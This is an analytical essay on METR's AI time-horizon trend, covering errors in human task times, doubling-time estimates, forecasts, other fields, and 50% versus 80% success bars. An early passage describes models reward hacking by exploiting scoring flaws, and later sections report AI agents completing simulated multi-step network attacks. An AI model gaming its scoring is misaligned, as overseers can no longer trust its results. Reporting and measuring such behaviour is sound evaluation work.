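With errors that large, the longest tasks in the set are probably shorter than METR thinks, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up at the top of the list. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models. When Barry capped every task at eight hours, recent models' horizons fell by 10 to 15%. He also added noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backward to a set with no noise. That suggested the best models' horizons were about 30% too long, but he could not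 rule out anything from zero to 60%.

Cheating makes even the count of successes uncertain. A model cheats, or "reward hacks", when it gets a passing score without doing the work, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Suppose that a model makes eight attempts at each task in a group of 16-hour tasks, and that on average it succeeds honestly in three, cheats in three and fails in two. METR could treat the cheating in three ways:

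| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | 50% horizon (with β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as success | 6 of 8 | 48 hours |
| Leave it out | 3 of 5 | 24 hours |
| Count it as failure | 3 of 8 | 9.6 hours |

The model did the same things in all three rows of this invented case. If newer models cheat more often than older ones, the choice also affects the doubling time.

### Why the doubling time moves less

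An error can change the slope of METR's line only if it affects models from different years differently. METR treats the length of each task as exactly known. In November 2026, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler tested how much errors in the human times matter. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for the uncertainty that comes from few attempts, failed attempts, and tasks that no person completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

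The horizons themselves moved much more than the doubling rate. People differ in how fast they work, and if METR's engineers as a group were too slow or too fast by a similar margin, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. AI wrote nearly all the code for this analysis, but ErnestScribbler published it, so others can check it.

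ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had stronger engineers on the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data to do so. If so, those engineers would have finished faster than average engineers, making the long tasks look too short and the newest models' horizons too low. True growth would then be faster than METR reports. Witkin worries about the opposite error, that the long tasks look too long.

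Changing the tasks can still shift the rate by more than 10%, as it did in January. Most of the reasonable alternatives Barry tried lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, which suggests that the remaining errors don't cancel out completely. The recent doubling time is therefore more likely to be a little too short than too long.

### What a doubling means at different lengths

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time people need makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Two statisticians at UC Berkeley, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on TH1.1. The simpler of their two models is:

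log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, and α is the AI system's ability. The function *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. In METR's formula *f* is a straight line, but Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and required only that it never decrease.

The curve was close to a straight line, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. So on METR's tasks, a 25-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a three-minute one. Suppose a model succeeds on 52% of three-minute tasks and 48% of 25-minute tasks, so its 50% horizon is around nine minutes. A small improvement that added three percentage points to both rates would push its horizon past 25 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five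 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold increase.

Both models were fitted to some families of tasks and then predicted the results on the others more accurately than a version of METR's formula, by all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, the methods gave almost the same curves.

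Their second model also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. In 83% of cases, an AI system either passed every attempt at a task or failed every one, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than single attempts at eight tasks. This makes METR's effective sample smaller than its number of runs, which is another reason the intervals around single models are wide.

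Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth. When they plotted each system's ability (α) instead of its horizon and rescaled it to fit METR's axis, it matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart seems to be a good record of rising ability, even though the minutes on its axis are unreliable for the GPT-4 era.

The finding matters more for forecasts. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than METR's current ones should keep the same relationship between length and difficulty. If difficulty barely rises between a week and a month, models will progress quickly from week-long tasks to month-long ones. If it rises steeply, that could take a long time even as models keep improving.

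Gregory Lewis (2026) makes a broader version of this objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. One degree Celsius is the same increase in heat anywhere on the scale, but no measure of AI capability has units like that. Lewis thinks that without such units nobody can establish that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall". So the horizons on METR's chart can double at regular intervals without AI improving by equal amounts each time.

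The past data are also consistent with several kinds of growth. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable growth models to the TH1.1 results. All four fit about equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ greatly. Moss still thinks METR's own analysis is broadly right.

### Whether growth sped up after 2023

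From GPT-2's two seconds in February 2019 to GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023, the time horizon doubled every 7.3 months. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, it doubled every 4.6 months. The next table shows how much longer the later doubling time becomes if Opus 4.6's true horizon was shorter.

| Assumption about Opus 4.6 | Horizon | Doubling time since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's estimate is right | 12 hours | 4.6 months |
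| Only the private tasks count | 7.2 hours | 5.0 months |
| The lower end of METR's interval is right | 5.3 hours | 5.4 months |
| Human times for long tasks are five times too long | 2.4 hours | 6.5 months |

In every row, the doubling time after GPT-4 is shorter than the 7.3 months before it. The last row requires a large error that affects the long tasks but not the short ones GPT-4 could do. Such an error isn't absurd, since the engineers METR hired took at least five times as long as its own staff on problems from METR's code.

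GPT-4's horizon is a weak point in this comparison. METR had estimated it at 5.4 minutes on its original tasks, instead of 3.5. With that figure and the fivefold error in human times, the doubling time would be 6.7 months before GPT-4 and 7.4 months after, so the speed-up would disappear. GPT-4 also falls within the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, where a small change in the tasks can change a horizon a lot.

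The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* treated TH1.1 as confirmation of the speed-up that METR had first suggested from six models. TH1.1 is not an independent test, because 155 of its 228 tasks come from the old set, although METR had also tested newer models by then.

Other measures give some support. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a speed-up on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that models take without outside tools, but it had only about a year of pre-reasoning-model results for comparison.

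The speed-up is therefore probably real for software tasks. Several errors in the same direction would be needed to remove it, and the errors researchers have measured are too small. The size of the speed-up is less certain. METR's 89-day doubling time is the fastest plausible estimate, but a doubling time of around five months since GPT-4 also fits the data.

### How the seven-month forecast fared

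Kwa and colleagues started their original projection from o1's 39-minute horizon in December 2024 and assumed one doubling about every seven months. That gives a horizon of about five hours for September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. METR's November estimate for models like Astra is about 40 hours, eight times as long. The projection would not have reached 40 hours until mid-2028, nearly two years after Astra's release.

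The faster rates can face the same test. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about one hour in February 2025, each rate implies a different horizon for September 2026:

| Doubling time | Horizon in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 7 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 19 hours |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 76 hours |
| METR's November estimate | About 40 hours |

A seven-month doubling time predicted far too little growth, and an 89-day doubling time predicted a horizon about twice the 40 hours measured. The actual increase implies a doubling time of about 104 days (three and a half months). The 40-hour figure comes from a new task set and could easily be off by a factor of two, which would put the doubling time between 88 and 129 days. Even at 129 days, growth since early 2025 has been clearly faster than the seven-month average.

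METR fitted a steeper line to only the 2024 and 2025 models and trusted it less because it rested on so few of them, but that line has so far been more accurate. If horizons keep doubling every 104 days, the best models will reach a horizon of one working month in spring 2027, more than two years before the paper's revised date of mid-2029.

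## Whether progress on software tasks stands for progress in other work

METR's doubling times come from tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, but people use them in forecasts about all kinds of work. The trend supports a broad case for urgency if AI is improving as quickly at law, management and laboratory science, but a narrower one if software is unusually easy for AI to learn.

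### Why software may be a favored case

Software may be an unusual case because of how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores each attempt, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. Models need a huge number of attempts, so scoring has to be fast and cheap. Code suits this method because a computer can run it against a set of tests. Mathematics does too, since a program can compare an answer with the known one. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven gains in both fields but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. It may take a year to find out whether the choice was good. Lee adds that in many workplaces people might disagree about whether a finished task was done well.

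METR has the same need for quick, cheap scoring. Witkin quotes the original paper's admission that automatic scoring restricts the format of solutions, which tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduce the need for value judgments. For instance, a task might ask for a program that sorts customer complaints into categories, with a hidden list of correct answers, but not which complaints the company should act on. So METR tests models on the kind of task that AI companies can most easily train them to do. Naam calls this a selection bias toward "cut and dry" tasks and thinks it distorts the results even within computer science.

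Tools added after training also help models more with software than with other work. Marcus thinks much of the recent progress probably comes from such tools, including code interpreters and programs that verify the models' output. An agent can run a faulty program, read the error message and try again, but it gets no such feedback on a bad business plan.

Easy checking may also explain why agents have completed some projects far longer than their horizons. Cotra cites the browser, the C compiler and a port of a giant game as projects where agents did better than a naive reading of their horizons would have suggested. A programmer can test a compiler, for example, by running it on existing programs.

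If AI has progressed quickly on software mainly because the results are easy to check, it should also do well at mathematics and hacking, and worse at work that depends on judgment. Most of the evidence fits this, but AI's difficulty with operating a computer by sight has another cause.

### Horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives time-horizon estimates for nine other benchmarks. Kwa writes in a note for METR that horizons were fairly similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use.

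In 2025, *Where's my ten minute AGI* described the gap between people and AI on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks. People completed about 73% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, and the best AI systems completed a little over 40%. By then, AI could do about half of the software tasks that take people an hour, and it could quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read. Kwa attributes the gap in computer use partly to poor perception. The gap is unlikely to come from difficulty in checking the work, because a program can usually confirm that an agent has changed a setting or saved a file. Models have improved since, so these gaps may now be quite different.

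A shorter horizon in one field matters less than it seems if horizons there grow as fast as in software. If software horizons are *k* times longer and both double every *T* months, the other field reaches any given length *T* · log₂(*k*) months later:

| Gap between the fields | Doublings behind | Delay if horizons double every 4 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 times | 5.3 | 21 months | 37 months |
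| 100 times | 6.6 | 27 months | 47 months |

If time horizons in another field grew at the same rate as those in software, even a 100-fold gap would delay that field by only two to four years. Different growth rates have a larger effect. If software horizons doubled every four months and those in another field doubled every 17, the slowest rate METR found, then over two years software horizons would grow 64-fold and the others less than threefold.

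METR's comparison across fields gives some evidence that rapid growth isn't confined to software. In the FAQ on its time-horizon page, METR says it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. But the individual growth rates are rough and vary widely. The comparison also uses only benchmarks, so it can't show whether AI is improving as quickly at work that nobody knows how to score.

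### When length doesn't predict difficulty

The method also assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI. This may not always be true, because price failed to predict a model's success on the freelance software jobs in OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark. Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why.

Price may be a poor measure of length. A client may pay more because the job is urgent or the skill is rare, and two freelancers may charge very different amounts for the same work. Or price may track length, but longer jobs of this kind may not be harder for AI. METR's method would then fail on them. Suppose a model completes 40% of the $100 jobs and 40% of the $10,000 jobs. Its success rate never crosses 50%, so it has no 50% horizon. If the model improved slightly and completed 51% of both, its horizon would be longer than any job in the set.

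SWE-Lancer consists of software jobs, so a move to an unfamiliar field can't explain the problem. Researchers who want to extend the trend to law or accounting would first have to show that the time people need predicts where AI fails in those fields. Kwa and colleagues showed this for METR's tasks, on average.

AI's abilities are uneven even within METR's task set. The forum post *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* rated the tasks on several factors and found that models did much better on some kinds than on others. Its author warns that the factors or the ratings may be flawed, and expects the unevenness to be greater across all possible tasks. The average over METR's tasks therefore depends on the mix of software work that METR chose.

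### Cyberattacks

Hacking is a useful test of whether the trend extends beyond METR's own tasks, because a different organization, AISI, has measured it. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. Three months later, it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The first estimate implies growth of about 2.8 times a year, and the second almost six times.

Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later exceeded both rates. AISI says it is unclear whether they mark the start of a faster trend. That caution is sensible, because AISI's estimate had already changed a great deal in three months.

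AISI also runs longer tests that it calls cyber ranges, which simulate an organization's network. An agent starts with access to the network and has to carry out an attack in several steps. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the results for two of them:

| Cyber range | What the agent must do | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
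| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a corporate network | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | A 7-step attack on an industrial control system | 3 of 10 attempts | No success reported |

Mythos was the first model to complete both attacks. With only ten attempts each, chance could easily explain the difference between six successes and three on The Last Ones, but at least one model linked dozens of steps into a complete attack. Mythos also succeeded less often on the seven-step attack than on the 32-step one, so the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty.

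Help Net Security gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks since late 2024, close to AISI's 4.7 months for cyber tasks. Two organizations with separate tests found nearly the same rate, which makes it less likely that METR's choice of tasks produced the fast growth. This agreement is weaker evidence about other fields, because hacking, like software development, consists largely of work with code, and a computer can often check whether an attack succeeded.

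### The November tests of judgment

METR's November 2026 update included tests of work that is harder to check. Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks relevant to AI research because they presented the update as evidence about abilities that could speed up that research. In one task, a model designs a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers score the design. In another, a model scores philosophical arguments, and the researchers compare its performance with people's.

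The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The results for designing evaluations are harder to interpret. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

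Both statements can be true if the bar marks an acceptable attempt but METR's staff would need a better one before using it. Newsroom America does not define the bar or give numerical scores, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The safest conclusion is that models have become better at designing evaluations but did not produce one that METR's staff found useful.

METR had already tested conceptual reasoning in September, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic (METR, 2026). One of the five tasks was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, so METR could measure the results with a clock. Another used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, so its results depended on people's opinions of those arguments.

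Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests in November and said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is progress, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from it. The judgment tasks are therefore good evidence that AI is weaker at some important work than at coding, but they don't show whether it is improving more slowly there.

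### Which urgent claims depend on software

Advocates can reply that the most dangerous uses of AI involve software, so a software trend is the right one to watch. Fox made this case for AI research, and the same reasoning applies even more directly to cyberattacks.

The reply works well for cyberattacks. We can estimate how soon AI will be able to attack computer networks without knowing whether it can manage an office. AISI has measured the relevant skills directly, and they are improving about as fast as METR's trend implies. The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents could break into a real company's systems. Simulated networks may be easier to attack than well-defended ones, so it's unclear from these results how much damage AI could do. But they support urgent work on cyber defense, even if AI makes little progress in other fields.

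Progress on software tasks only partly stands for progress in AI research. Writing and running code is a large share of that research, and agents are getting better at it, but their success depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI reported in November that its agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Some of the difference may come from the length of the tasks. Still, the lowest rate was for writing code, so even programming can be hard for agents. Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, and that work is closer to METR's judgment tasks.

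But AI can speed up research without being able to do all of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, which found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to the use of AI, though it considered that number very uncertain. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to settle the disagreement.

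The Anthropic estimate has the same weakness as METR's chart. METR warned that the index behind the estimate measures tasks that are easy to verify and might exaggerate the real improvement. AI that is good at checkable work could be helping Anthropic build models that are even better at checkable work, without improving as quickly at judgment. METR added that the estimate could also be too low if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because individual gains don't equal a speedup for the whole company.

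METR has some direct evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research, so that claim holds despite the objection about software. The time-horizon trend is not enough to show that AI will soon do the research without people, because that would also require progress in judgment, which nobody has yet measured well.

This objection most weakens forecasts about jobs and general intelligence. METR says in its FAQ that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, partly because its tasks come from so few fields. Marcus points out that a model with a 16-hour horizon on software tasks may still be unable to watch a new two-hour Hollywood movie and discuss the plot sensibly. He also notes that Claude Mythos Preview was close to the earlier trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure, although that index also relies on benchmarks.

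A software time horizon is weak evidence about whether an AI could carry out laboratory procedures, and therefore about any danger that depends on them. It is better evidence about whether an AI could write code to control laboratory equipment, but a person or a robot would still have to do the physical steps.

Advocates also argue that progress in software could lead to progress in other jobs. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, researchers may sooner find ways to train models for work that is hard to check. Software progress would then be an early warning of broader change, as Fox suggests. This argument depends on whether faster research would solve the problem of checking, which may itself require the kind of judgment that models lack. Faster coding alone wouldn't shorten the wait to see whether a business decision, a medical treatment or a new law has worked.

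## Whether 50% success is the right bar

METR could have drawn its chart for any success rate but made 50% the headline figure. Critics such as Marcus think this bar is too low to show whether anyone can rely on AI. A higher bar gives much shorter horizons, so AI reaches any given task length later. This matters more to the urgency argument for work that needs near-perfect reliability.

### Why METR chose 50%

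Kwa and colleagues followed a convention from item response theory, the statistics behind many school tests, which looks for the difficulty at which someone has an even chance of success. The convention also suits the logistic curve that METR fits to each model's results. Once METR has a model's *h* and β, the horizon at any success rate *p* is:

horizon at *p* = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50%, the bracket equals one, so the horizon is *h*. At 80%, the bracket is a quarter, and the horizon also depends on β, the steepness of the curve. β is hard to estimate. In his March 2026 note for METR, Barry found that using one β for all models predicted their results better than giving each model its own.

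Tasks near a model's 50% horizon also give METR plenty of successes and failures to count. A horizon measured at a very high success rate depends on a few failures, some of which may come from faulty tasks.

### What changes at 80%

On its original task set, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. The gap is a factor of 10.7, or about 3.4 doublings. Models would reach 4 hours 49 minutes at 80% success about 14 months after Opus 4.5 if horizons double every four months, or about 24 months after if they double every seven. For someone who needs four successes out of five, the 50% chart therefore gives dates one to two years too early.

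| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 times |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | About 70 minutes | About 10 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | About 4 hours | At least 4 times |

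The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread that cites METR's report on GPT-5. Barry's analysis implies the 80% figure for Opus 4.6, and Naam gives a rounded 80% figure for Mythos. METR measured the last two models on TH1.1 with its corrected curve fitting, so their rows aren't strictly comparable with the others.

Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes. Kwa's January 2026 note for METR explains why the 80% figure may understate Opus 4.5's improvement on short tasks. METR fits only two numbers per model, so a single curve has to cover both easy and hard tasks. If a model starts to succeed at very long tasks, its curve flattens, and its 80% horizon can fall even though the model does no worse on short ones. Kwa calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought". He would prefer a more flexible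 curve, but METR has too few tasks to fit one well.

A few failures on easy tasks have a similar effect. When Barry removed Opus 4.6's failures on the short tasks, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

Most of the errors Barry found exaggerate the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. The curve-fitting penalty that had raised strong models' 50% horizons also lowered their 80% horizons, and it was still in place when METR published the figures for Opus 4.5. Errors in the human times also make 80% horizons look too short, perhaps by about a fifth. When Barry corrected for these errors and used one β for all models, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 7 hours 51 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 30 minutes at 80%. This fivefold gap is in line with the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues found for earlier models. It means that models reach a given horizon at 80% success about nine months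 after they reach it at 50%, using the four-month doubling time, or about 16 months after, using the seven-month one.

### Marcus's objection and the shape of the 80% chart

Marcus wrote in May 2026 that reliability has been the key problem with generative AI, and that a graph based on only 50% success "does not address reliable performance". He accepted that METR's 80% chart has the same general shape, with shorter time horizons. But he added that nobody has data at 95% or 99%, so nobody knows whether progress at those success rates will continue.

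Fox had already answered part of this objection in his briefing for policymakers. He agreed that many real tasks need more than 50% reliability, but pointed out that the trend is also exponential at 80%. Kwa and colleagues' measurements support him, with a doubling time of 204 days at 80% and 207 days at 50%, a difference well within the margin of error. Even Witkin, who rejects the time-horizon chart, agrees that the two rates are similar.

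Fox admitted in a footnote that the 80% chart was more ambiguous about whether progress had sped up since 2024. That was reasonable at the time, since the best 80% horizon had risen only from 20 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to 32 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. METR has since added Mythos, whose 80% horizon of four hours is 12 times that of o3, after about a year. The recent speed-up now appears at 80% too, although the change of task set and the corrected software account for some of the increase.

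The evidence is much weaker for success rates above 80%. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. But if β is the same for every model, METR's formula makes the horizon at any success rate a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon. The trend lines for 80%, 95% and 99% are then parallel regardless of how models actually perform.

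The formula can still give a rough idea of how much later models would meet a stricter bar. The next table assumes a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. The last two columns show the delay between models reaching 40 hours at 50% success and reaching 40 hours at the success rate in that row.

| Success rate | Implied horizon | If horizons double every 4 months | If horizons double every 7 months |
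|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 510 hours | 15 months earlier | 26 months earlier |
| 50% | 40 hours | – | – |
| 80% | 8 hours | 9 months later | 16 months later |
| 95% | 1 hour 19 minutes | 20 months later | 35 months later |
| 98% | 26 minutes | 26 months later | 46 months later |
| 99% | 12 minutes | 31 months later | 54 months later |

The rows for 95% and above could easily be too optimistic, because the logistic curve assumes that a model almost never fails at very easy tasks, and real models sometimes do. A model that failed 2% of even the easiest tasks would have no 99% horizon.

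### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon yet

Marcus is right that METR's tasks leave room to measure models at 95% success, because models don't solve nearly all of them that reliably. But Kwa and colleagues said in the original paper that they had too little data to measure a 95% horizon with confidence, so that room doesn't help much.

A 99% horizon would be even harder to measure. Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length. That number is statistically reasonable, because a model that fails 1% of tasks has about a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row. TH1.1 has 228 tasks in total, with lengths from one second to 30 hours. More attempts at each task wouldn't compensate for having too few tasks, since an agent's attempts at the same task usually end the same way. The tasks must also be realistic enough to include whatever would make the AI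 fail in actual use.

Measuring a 99% horizon would also require almost all of the tasks to be free of faults. If 2% of them had broken scoring or impossible instructions, a perfect model would score 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. METR's original tasks fell far short of that standard. In January 2026, METR changed or removed 68 of the 170, mostly because of faults like these.

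Marcus is right that no one has shown exponential progress at the reliability many businesses want. But people would struggle to meet a 99% bar too. Barry cites research that found people fail at trivial tasks between one time in 200 and one time in 100. Employers get dependable work from fallible people partly by checking it, and they can do the same with AI where the work is easy to check.

### How checking and retrying change the bar

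Suppose a task takes a person 16 hours. An AI attempt costs as much as half an hour of that person's pay, and the person needs an hour to check the result. If the AI tries until it succeeds, the average cost is 1.5 hours of the person's pay divided by the AI's chance of success, so using it saves money whenever that chance is above about 9%. If checking takes eight hours instead of one, the AI has to succeed more than 53% of the time to save money.

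This assumes every new attempt has the same chance of success, which is too generous. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so even with unlimited retries it could complete at most about two-thirds of them. A person would still have to do the rest, after paying for a few failed attempts.

If nobody checks the work, the right bar depends on the cost of a mistake. When a mistake costs 100 times as much as the work, an AI loses money if it fails even one percentage point more often than a person. Kwa's 98% bar is for tasks like these, where reliability is critical and the result is hard to check.

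A reader commenting under Marcus's post drew the same distinction. Programmers who review each result can keep the good ones and discard the rest, so a tool that fails half the time may still be very useful to them. The reader thought a company sending the output straight to customers would need a success rate between 95% and 99.9%.

### Office work, AI research and cyberattacks

Unsupervised office work needs a high success rate. An assistant who handles 20 requests a day would make ten mistakes a day at 50% success, four at 80% and about two a week at 98%. Checking the assistant's work is often little faster than doing it, since someone who wants to be sure that a meeting suits everyone has to read the same emails. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organization's standard for an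 employee, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Marcus's objection is strongest for this kind of work, and METR's 50% chart is a poor guide to when AI could replace office staff.

AI research can tolerate more failure because most ideas fail anyway. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR interviewed two of the contest's most active participants, who had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, but called that figure very uncertain.

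METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each per run and looked for the budget at which AI and people would achieve the same improvement. That budget ranged from $0 to $3,300, and below it the AI achieves more for the same money. This method doesn't require anyone to choose a success rate, because the total already includes the cost of failed attempts. The results also show that checking can take effort even when a clock measures the result. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but careful verification by METR showed that their gains were random noise.

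The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic, where staff used AI mainly as an assistant, also suggests that AI can speed up research well before it becomes highly reliable. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". AI would then need to be more reliable, because researchers who check its work less would build later experiments on mistakes they hadn't noticed. The 50% horizon is therefore a reasonable guide to when AI can assist researchers, but it probably gives too early a date for when AI can replace them.

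For cyberattacks, even 50% may be too strict a bar. An attacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked, and can try again or move on to another target. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts. If attempts are independent, an attacker with that success rate would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. An attacker with a 1% success rate who tried 1,000 organizations would break into about ten.

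METR's formula gives a time horizon about 13 times longer at a 10% success rate than at 50%, though METR has no tasks long enough to test this. The lower bar is less suitable for an attacker who wants one particular, well-defended target, since each failure may alert the defenders. A low success rate is also useful to defenders who use AI to search their own systems for flaws, because they can confirm a flaw before they act on it.

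### What the bar does to the urgency argument

A stricter bar delays the dates in the urgency argument but doesn't change how fast horizons grow. Since early 2025, horizons have doubled every 104 days. At that rate, the best models would complete month-long software tasks with 50% success in spring 2027. If their 80% horizons are a fifth as long as their 50% horizons, they would reach 80% success on those tasks around the end of that year. If the formula holds at 98%, which nobody has tested, they would reach 98% success in early 2029.

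Governments therefore have more time to prepare for AI that replaces office workers than the 50% chart implies, but they shouldn't count on extra time to prepare for cyberattacks. Even the date for month-long tasks at 98% success leaves little room if safeguards take three years to build, since work that began in November 2026 would finish in late 2029. If horizons went back to doubling every seven months, that date would move to about the end of 2031, leaving time to build the safeguards first.

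## Whether benchmark horizons match real work

In May 2025, Anson Ho of Epoch AI described a puzzle in *Where's my ten minute AGI*. According to METR's chart, the best AI could do about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour, yet billions of people were still writing their own emails, most of which take less than an hour.

Ho considered whether people were just slow to adopt the tools. He cited a 2025 survey in which 27% of respondents had never intentionally used AI at work. Of those, 58% said AI tools were not helpful, required or used in their job, and only 14% said they didn't understand how to use them. Ho called this evidence weak, but he thought the main obstacles were limits on what AI could do, because METR's tasks are mostly software, 50% success is too low for many jobs, and real tasks depend on context.

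Ho went through emails he had received and asked why AI had not written them. One followed up on an earlier conversation, one asked for feedback, and one concerned a possible job. AI could produce a reasonable-sounding version of any of them in seconds, but it lacked information about what people had said in the earlier conversation and what the sender wanted from the new one. Ho thought that fully automating email might require people to record many of their in-person conversations, which would raise privacy problems.

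Human working time is a poor measure of how much context a task needs, because a ten-minute email can depend on years of acquaintance. METR defines context as information that experienced employees use but that is missing from the task description and unknown to most outside experts. For example, someone who maintains a program remembers its past bugs and knows whether the organization prefers a quick patch or a thorough repair. METR's tasks need much less context than a typical task in the middle of a larger project, since an outsider has to be able to do them from the instructions.

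Ho still accepted the trend, and thought the seven-month doubling time mattered more than the one-hour horizon. One reader of his essay expected AI to improve more slowly on tests that track economic value more closely. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that such tests would be harder by a constant factor, but that AI would improve on them at a similar rate. If Kwa is right, forecasts based on METR's chart are early by a fixed number of doublings, but if the other reader is right, the error grows every year.

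### How METR's tasks differ from a job

Suppose a bug makes an online shop charge some customers the wrong amount. The table compares METR's tasks with the job of fixing it.

| | METR's tasks | Fixing the shop's bug |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The instructions state it | A customer writes that "the total is wrong" |
| Background | An outsider has enough to start | One colleague remembers why the code rounds prices that way |
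| Other people | None | Someone else is editing the same file |
| Scarce resources | Seldom an issue | The team can use the test server for an hour a day |
| Mistakes | Seldom ruin the attempt | A bad repair charges people twice |
| Judging the result | A program does it | A reviewer also asks whether others will understand the code |

Most of these differences come from METR's own list, which Witkin quotes to criticize the chart. Lee adds that people in real workplaces may not know what needs doing, and their goals may change as they work.

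These complications slow people down too. If they make a programmer take a day instead of an hour to fix the shop's bug, the task's length on METR's scale already reflects part of the difficulty. They distort the horizon only if they hinder AI more than they hinder people.

METR rated its tasks for messiness and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but that success rose about as fast on both. This supports Kwa's prediction only weakly, because METR wrote that its checks could detect only large differences between trends, and could not rule out that progress is meaningfully slower on the full range of work that software engineers do.

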